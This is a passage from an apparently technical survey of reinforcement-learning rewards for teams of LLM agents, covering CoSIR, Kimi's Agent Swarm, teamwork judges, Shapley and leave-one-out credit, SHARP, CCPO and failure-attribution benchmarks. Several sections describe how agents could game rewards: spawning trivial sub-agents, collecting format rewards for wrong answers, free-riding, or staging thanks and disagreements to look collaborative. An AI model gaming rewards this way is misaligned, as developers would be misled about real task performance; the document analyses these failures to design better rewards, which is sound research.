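| BenchForm (answers under peer pressure) | 51.8 | 53.1 | 41.9 | 47.7 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
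| Einstein Puzzles (shared logic puzzles) | 4.3 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Collaboration Tax (divided information or duties) | 35.0 | 38.8 | 20.0 | 22.2 | 6.0 | 8.2 |
| **Average** | 52.0 | 54.9 | 47.8 | 51.1 | 30.2 | 33.7 |

CoSIR leads by 3.0 to 3.6 points on average. Many of the individual differences are no larger than the variation between runs, but CoSIR scored higher in 19 of the 21 comparisons and tied in another. Outcome-only training raised the average scores of the two smaller models by less than half a point. General skills barely changed, with differences of −0.6 to +0.8 points on tests of maths, knowledge and following instructions.

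The experiment doesn't show that CoSIR beats outcome-only training on the tasks a developer cares about, because both methods trained only on the game. CoSIR also gave feedback on every statement and question, while outcome-only training gave one result for a whole discussion, so some of the gain may come from more frequent feedback rather than from measuring information in bits.

The method is hard to extend to open-ended work, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because a program needs all the relevant facts to calculate a message's value. A developer could still build a training version of the booking task in which one agent has the fare rules and another has the list of flights.

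### Rewarding agents for working in parallel

In some teams, a main agent contributes to the collaboration by dividing a task sensibly among sub-agents that work at the same time. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a report on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes one such system, Agent Swarm. According to Kimi's announcement, Agent Swarm can run up to 100 sub-agents and cut execution time by a factor of up to 4.5.

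Training changes only the main agent, and the sub-agents stay fixed. A common failure, which Kimi calls "serial collapse", is that the main agent ignores its sub-agents and does everything itself. To prevent this, the reward includes two extra terms:

$$r = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}$$

Here $r_{\text{perf}}$ is the result of the task, $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the main agent for starting sub-agents, and $r_{\text{finish}}$ depends on the share of sub-agents that finish their work. The last term discourages the main agent from starting sub-agents that never complete anything, but the main agent could still score well on it by giving sub-agents trivial jobs.

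According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the main protection is that $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink to zero during training. Suppose both constants start at 0.2 and both extra terms can reach 1. A main agent that starts many pointless sub-agents and gives a wrong answer can earn 0.4 early in training but nothing at the end. However, the final reward still doesn't penalise pointless sub-agents unless they make the result worse.

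The survey describes $r_{\text{parallel}}$ as a reward for real gains in speed, but Kimi's own formula labels it an "instantiation reward", for creating sub-agents. Rewarding speed and rewarding the creation of sub-agents could encourage quite different behaviour. The survey also notes that the company hasn't published enough detail for others to reproduce the method.

*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) also rewards parallel work, based on the number of calls the main agent makes in each round. This is one part of a "diversity" reward, which training adds to rewards for correctness, format and efficiency. The format and diversity rewards can total 2, while a right answer earns 1, so an agent could earn more for a wrong answer with full format and diversity rewards than for a right answer with neither.

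The number of sub-agents running at once is a poor predictor of the time saved. *SwarmBench* (2026) tested several models as main agents and found that Kimi K2.5 kept the most sub-agents running at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time while running a moderate number.

A ratio of sequential to parallel work can also mislead. Suppose a main agent takes 10 steps, and three sub-agents take 20, 20 and 5 steps side by side. All this work would take 55 steps if done one after another, but takes 30 with the sub-agents in parallel, a speed-up of 1.8. If the main agent adds two useless sub-agents with 20 steps each, the ratio rises to $95/30 = 3.2$, although the task still takes 30 steps. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) uses a ratio of this kind to measure its agents but keeps it out of the reward, so agents cannot increase their reward by adding useless work.

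More sub-agents can still improve results. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, the model card for *Kimi K2.5* reports a score of 60.6 for a single agent and 78.4 for the swarm. But a single agent with better context management scored 74.9, so most of the gain didn't require a team. In programming, *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) found that parallel sub-agents raised the final score only slightly on randomly chosen tasks, at several times the cost. A reward for parallel work should therefore at least subtract the cost of the extra agents.

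### Asking a judge to grade teamwork

For ordinary conversations, a developer could ask an LLM judge to grade the collaboration directly, for instance against a rubric based on the four behaviours listed earlier. Such a grade is useful for training only if higher grades go with better results, and there is little available evidence on whether they do.

Chen and colleagues used a published list of team failures to grade conversations from before and after CoSIR training. The share of conversations in which an agent ignored a teammate's input fell from 26.3% to 22.8%, and the share in which an agent went ahead without clarification it needed fell from 36.4% to 32.0%. But the average number of failure types per conversation barely changed, from 3.29 to 3.20, even though all three models had improved on every task.

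The grades also didn't match a more direct measure of sharing. On HiddenBench, all three models disclosed more of their private facts after training, with Qwen3-4B, for example, going from 24.5% to 33.9%. Yet the share of conversations graded as withholding information barely changed (18.5% before and 18.7% after). The grades also cover two other tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

Responsiveness would be an especially poor basis for a grade. The table shows the three models on HiddenBench before training, in per cent.

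| Model | Private facts shared | Messages that respond to a teammate | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.5 | 59.4 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.5 | 64.0 | 64.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9.9 | 93.1 | 33.9 |

Gemma responded to its teammates most often, shared the fewest facts, and had by far the lowest score. Even sharing is an imperfect guide, since the two Qwen models scored about the same although one shared almost three times as many facts. The models differ in general ability, so we can't tell from these figures what caused the scores. Still, they show that a judge could easily prefer the team that sounds most attentive over the most successful one.

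Training on such a judge's grades would encourage agents merely to appear collaborative. They might thank each other, ask questions whose answers they already have, or stage a disagreement and then resolve it. CoSIR's program penalises questions an agent can already answer because it has access to what each agent has read. A judge would have to infer this from the conversation, so it should at least see each agent's private information.

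Before using a teamwork judge, a developer can run two tests. In the first, the developer hides the final result from the judge, so that success doesn't influence the grade, and compares the grades for successful and failed attempts at the same task. In the second, the developer removes a highly graded message and lets the team continue several times from that point. If the team succeeds just as often without the message, the judge was probably rewarding a message that looked collaborative but didn't help.

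If the judge passes, its grade should have a small weight. With $R = \text{success} + 0.2 \times \text{teamwork}$ and a teamwork grade between 0 and 1, a failed team earns at most 0.2 and a successful one at least 1. This limit doesn't help when every team in a group fails, because GRPO would scale small differences in the teamwork grades up to full-sized advantages. In those groups it is safer to leave the grade out and reward only effects that a program can confirm, such as a needed fact reaching an agent that lacked it.

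## Dividing a team's score among its agents

CoSIR and MAPORL score a message by its effect on teammates. Another approach estimates how much each agent contributed to the team's final result.

When every agent receives the team's result as its reward, an idle agent is rewarded for its teammates' work, which researchers call free-riding. Suppose a search agent sometimes finds useful evidence and sometimes just replies "sounds good". Its team succeeds 90% of the time with the evidence and 50% of the time without it. Over many attempts, the useful search averages a reward of 0.9 and the idle reply 0.5, so a shared reward does favour searching. But the reward in any one attempt also depends on luck and on the teammates' actions, so the idle reply gets a positive advantage whenever the team succeeds. The agent may therefore need many attempts to learn that searching works better. Dividing the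 score is meant to give each agent a clearer signal.

### Three ways to divide the same result

Suppose a team has a solver, a searcher and a checking agent. The solver succeeds 40% of the time alone, 70% with the searcher, 50% with the checking agent, and 90% with both. Any group without the solver scores 0, because no agent in it gives an answer.

The simplest method divides the team's score of 0.9 equally, so each of the three agents gets 0.3. A second method, called leave-one-out credit, removes one agent at a time and credits it with the resulting drop in the team's score. Without the searcher, the score falls from 0.9 to 0.5, so the searcher gets 0.4.

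The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, imagines the agents joining the team one by one. Each agent gets the increase in the score when it joins, averaged over every possible order:

| Order of joining | Solver | Searcher | Checking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, searcher, checking agent | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Solver, checking agent, searcher | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Searcher, solver, checking agent | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
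| Searcher, checking agent, solver | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Checking agent, solver, searcher | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Checking agent, searcher, solver | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Let $v$ be the score of a group, and let $B_o$ be the group that has already joined when agent $i$ arrives in order $o$. In a team of $n$ agents, the share of agent $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{o}\big[v(B_o + i) - v(B_o)\big],$$

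where $B_o + i$ is the same group with agent $i$ added, and $n!$ is the number of possible orders, which is 6 for three agents. The three methods give these results:

| Agent | Equal shares | Removing one agent | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Searcher | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Checking agent | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| **Total before rounding** | 0.90 | 1.50 | 0.90 |

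Removing one agent at a time gives credits that total 1.5 because the searcher's evidence is worthless without the solver, so the same gain is counted for both agents. Shapley shares always add up to the team's score. They also give no credit to an agent that never changes the score, and equal credit to interchangeable agents.

Giving agents rewards that add up to more than the team's reward does no harm by itself in GRPO, which uses only the variation in each agent's reward between attempts. Giving each agent a third of the team's reward therefore has the same effect as giving each agent all of it.

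Redundant agents are a bigger problem for leave-one-out credit. Suppose a team has two searchers. Either one raises the solver's success rate from 0.4 to 0.7, and adding the other doesn't raise it further. Removing one searcher leaves the success rate at 0.7, so both get zero credit, even though the rate would fall to 0.4 if both stopped searching. The Shapley value gives each searcher 0.05 and the solver 0.60.

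Both methods need the scores of teams with missing agents, so the developer has to rerun the task without some of the agents.

### SHARP: hiding a worker's output

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (February 2026) introduced SHARP. It trains a planner, which splits a question into subtasks, and workers, which search the web or run code. A single model plays every role with different prompts, so the credit each role receives determines which role's text is reinforced in training.

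To calculate a worker's credit, the program hides that worker's output, gets a new final answer and checks it. The paper describes this as an approximation of the Shapley value, but it is leave-one-out credit. In the example above, it would give the searcher 0.4 and not 0.18. If $R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $R_{-m}$ is the result without worker $m$, the worker's reward is

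$$r_m = 0.9R + 0.9\,(R - R_{-m}) + 0.1\,r_{\text{tool}},$$

where $r_{\text{tool}}$ measures whether its tool calls were valid. Leaving that last term aside, a worker that the team needed in order to succeed earns 1.8, and one that made no difference to a success earns 0.9. A worker that turned a success into a failure gets −0.9. SHARP therefore reduces the reward for free-riding but doesn't remove it.

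The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. Idle workers lower this average, which discourages the planner from creating them, but harmful workers lower it no more than idle ones do.

The table compares SHARP with a single trained agent and with MATPO, which gives every agent the team's result. All three use Qwen3-8B, and the scores are percentages of questions answered correctly.

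| Method | MuSiQue | GAIA (text only) | WebWalkerQA | FRAMES | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, GRPO | 45.9 | 28.0 | 7.5 | 30.2 | 27.9 |
| MATPO | 47.0 | 31.7 | 7.5 | 37.1 | 30.8 |
| SHARP | 50.8 | 33.7 | 8.5 | 37.3 | 32.6 |

The paper's headline 14% improvement over multi-agent systems is a relative gain over several baselines, one of them untrained. Against MATPO, the closest comparison, SHARP gained 1.75 points on average, or about 6%. Its largest gain, on the 200 MuSiQue test questions, equals about eight more correct answers. The MuSiQue score rose to 47.6 when only the planner received credit and to 48.0 when only the workers did, so most of the gain required crediting both.

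Calculating credit for every worker almost doubled the training time, from 684 to 1,345 seconds per batch. The paper doesn't test whether MATPO would catch up if it trained for twice as long. The team trained with SHARP did use fewer tokens per question, about 8,300 instead of 9,100.

SHARP also raised the share of worker calls that helped from 11.0% to 13.0% and lowered the share that hurt from 5.5% to 4.4%. More than 80% of calls still made no difference to whether the answer was right. Some of those workers may have been redundant rather than idle, but this test can't distinguish the two.

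Mistakes in the answer key also lead to mistakes in assigning credit. One question asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker reported that formal parties didn't exist yet, and the team answered accordingly. With the worker's report hidden, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican", which the answer key counted as correct. The paper presents this as an example of a harmful worker, although the worker was right about the history.

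### Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization: letting the solver work alone

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, apply leave-one-out credit to a team of two. A Thinker writes out some reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. The method, CCPO, dates from March 2026. It also has the Solver answer the question alone, and gives the Thinker the difference between the two results:

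$$\Delta = R_{\text{team}} - R_{\text{solo}}$$

The Thinker gets 1 if the team is right and the Solver alone is wrong, 0 if the results are the same, and −1 if the team is wrong and the Solver alone is right. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to mark, so the Solver gets a mixture of the team's score and the solo score. The team's score counts more if the Thinker has been helpful in the past.

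Li and colleagues prove that the raw difference between the shared reward and the solo score gives the Thinker's updates the same average direction as the shared reward alone, because the solo run doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote. The possible benefit of subtracting the solo score is less noise, which they prove happens if the solo score is a better point of comparison than zero.

However, GRPO already compares each attempt with the group's average, which is usually a much better baseline than zero. Suppose the team's results on four attempts are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and four separate solo runs give 1, 0, 1 and 0. Subtracting the solo results from the team's gives the Thinker credits of 0, 1, −1 and 0. Its message in the first attempt gets no credit, even though the team succeeded, because an unrelated solo run also succeeded. The solo runs can therefore add noise compared with ordinary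 GRPO.

The results are mixed. Li and colleagues trained four models on maths problems and compared CCPO with a shared reward. On MATH-500, CCPO scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher with every model. Across all five maths tests, it scored higher in 13 of 18 comparisons and lower in the other five. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, the differences ranged from a gain of 15 points to a loss of 12.5. With another training algorithm, GSPO, CCPO lowered one model's MATH-500 score from 87.0 to 84.4.

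The experiments are weak evidence that CCPO works better than the shared reward, because each result comes from a single run and CCPO used more computation. They do show that the trained Solvers were using the Thinker's messages. When Li and colleagues removed the Thinker after training, accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 1.4 to 4.6 points in the three models they tested.

The same paper tests SEPO, a method that takes less compute because it needs no solo runs. Each agent rates itself and its teammate. The reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the ratings adjust it by at most 0.2. A higher rating raises an agent's reward after a right answer and lowers it after a wrong one. With GSPO, SEPO scored higher than the shared reward on some tests and lower on others. On AMC23, for instance, it scored 2.5 points higher with one model and 7.5 points lower with another.

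### A proposal for credit after success and blame after failure

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, November 2025) proposes using real Shapley values and then dividing each agent's share among its messages. The paper presents only the theory and leaves all experiments to later work, whereas SHARP and CCPO have both been tested in training experiments.

To find out how a smaller team would have done, the program replays the original attempt up to the missing agent's first turn. The remaining agents then continue, while the missing agent does nothing or a fixed older model takes its place. If an older copy of the searcher replaces the current one, the searcher's credit measures its improvement since that copy rather than the value of searching.

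After a success, a judge labels each message +1 if it furthers the agent's overall contribution, −1 if it works against it, and 0 if it does neither. If agent $i$ has a Shapley share of $\phi_i$ and sent $k_i$ messages, message $t$ earns

$$r_{i,t} = \phi_i\left[\frac{1}{k_i} + \lambda\,(s_{i,t} - \bar s_i)\right],$$

where $s_{i,t}$ is the message's label, $\bar s_i$ is the average label of the agent's messages, and $\lambda$ is at most ½. Suppose that the searcher's share is 0.18 and that its three messages have the labels +1, 0 and −1. With $\lambda = ½$, they earn 0.15, 0.06 and −0.03. These add up to 0.18, so the searcher can't increase its total by sending more messages that change nothing.

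If the team fails, its score is zero, so the agents' Shapley shares add up to zero. Yang and colleagues argue that such shares would blur responsibility and could penalise agents that tried to fix the problem. Their framework instead looks for the first harmful message. A judge reads the first half of the attempt and decides whether the team is still on track. If so, the search moves to the second half; otherwise it stays in the first. Repeating this finds one message among 16 in about four checks. Training then teaches the agent to prefer a better message at that point, and a second judge credits later messages that try to repair the damage.

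This search can pick the wrong message when an agent fixes an earlier error. Suppose an agent makes an error in message 3, a teammate fixes it in message 9, and a new error in message 12 ruins the task. After eight messages the team is off track, so the search moves to the first half and identifies message 3 as the cause, even though that error had been fixed before the task failed.

### Can a model tell which agent caused a failure?

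Rewards based on blame need an accurate way to find the agent and step at fault. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this, Who&When. It has 184 failed attempts by 127 agent teams. In each attempt, three experts identified the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The experts spent 84 hours in total and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels.

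Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of asking a language model to find the error. The model was best at identifying the agent that made the error when it saw the whole record at once (53.5% accuracy), and best at identifying the step where it happened when it saw one step at a time (only 14.2%). On the longest records, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost always missed the right step.

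Newer methods do better, but they still miss the exact step in at least half of the cases. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, October 2026) introduced EMFA, which traces the final mistake back through the messages that contributed to it. EMFA picks up to four suspect steps and asks a model whether correcting each one would have made the task succeed. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested other methods on TraceElephant, a set of 220 failures that also records what each agent read.

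| Method and test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' best methods, Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| EMFA, Who&When, 58 records from a hand-built team | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| EMFA, Who&When, 126 records from automatically built teams | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Agent reading the record, TraceElephant | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| The same agent, also able to rerun the task, TraceElephant | 66.7% | 33.3% |

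EMFA's lead over the previous best method on the hand-built team is only 3.45 points, or two of the 58 records. The TraceElephant results are for a model that knew the right answer to the task. Without that answer, the agent that only read the record found the right step 26.1% of the time. Seeing what each agent read helped more than rerunning the task. When Chen and colleagues removed what each agent read and the description of the team, accuracy in finding the step fell from 30% to 17%.

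Models trained for this task haven't solved it either. AgenTracer is Qwen3-8B trained on 2,500 labelled failures, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). In Liao and colleagues' comparison, it found the right step in 20.7% of the records from the hand-built team and 37.3% of the others. EMFA's results come from GPT-4o, an old model. Three newer open models did worse in the same system, perhaps because its prompts suited GPT-4o.

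Part of the difficulty is that a failure may not have a single cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently labelled 289 attempts disagreed about the faulty step in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect the team to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code. The paper argues that earlier benchmarks make models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer.

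That makes the models look better, but it doesn't make it any safer to train agents on the blame they assign. If a method finds the labelled step a third of the time, two-thirds of its penalties go to other steps, and even the label may be one opinion among several. A cautious developer could penalise only the steps that several judges independently blame. The current methods are more useful for finding patterns across many failures. Over all the failures of the hand-built team, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the agent most often at fault, which could help a developer decide which agent to improve.

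### Larger teams, changing teammates and repaired errors

The number of possible groups doubles with every agent added, from 8 for three agents to 1,024 for ten. Instead of running every group, a developer can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of joining orders. With 20 orders and ten agents, this still takes up to 200 extra runs per attempt. For 16 attempts at each of 64 tasks, the total is up to 204,800 runs, compared with 10,240 for removing one agent at a time. The developer can do the runs in parallel, and many can reuse the start of the original attempt, but the task needs an environment that the program can reset.

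Each run is also scored only 0 or 1. In the three-agent example, the searcher's true leave-one-out credit is 0.4. Estimating that credit from ten runs with the searcher and ten without it would give a standard error of 0.18, so a single pair of runs provides very little information about it.

Even an accurate credit goes out of date as teammates learn. Suppose the solver learns to do some searching itself, so that it and the checking agent score 0.8 without the searcher. If the full team still scores 0.9, the searcher's leave-one-out credit falls from 0.4 to 0.1, although its work is as good as before. The developer therefore has to keep recalculating credits with the current team. If the searcher stops contributing because its credit is low, the team may also do worse on harder tasks, where the solver still needs help.

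When agents can repair each other's mistakes, the right agent to blame depends on each agent's job. Suppose one agent misreads the fare rules, and a checking agent that should have caught the mistake approves the booking. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the first agent made the decisive error, because its mistake was the earliest one whose correction would have saved the task. Chen and colleagues' definition instead makes the checking agent responsible, because the team could still have recovered until that agent missed the mistake.

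Penalising only the first agent or only the checking agent would give the other no reason to be more careful. A developer can penalise both if the checking agent had access to the fare rules. If the checking agent catches the mistake and the booking succeeds, leave-one-out credit rewards that agent but may give the first agent zero rather than a penalty. A separate check of the fare report would still catch the first agent's error.
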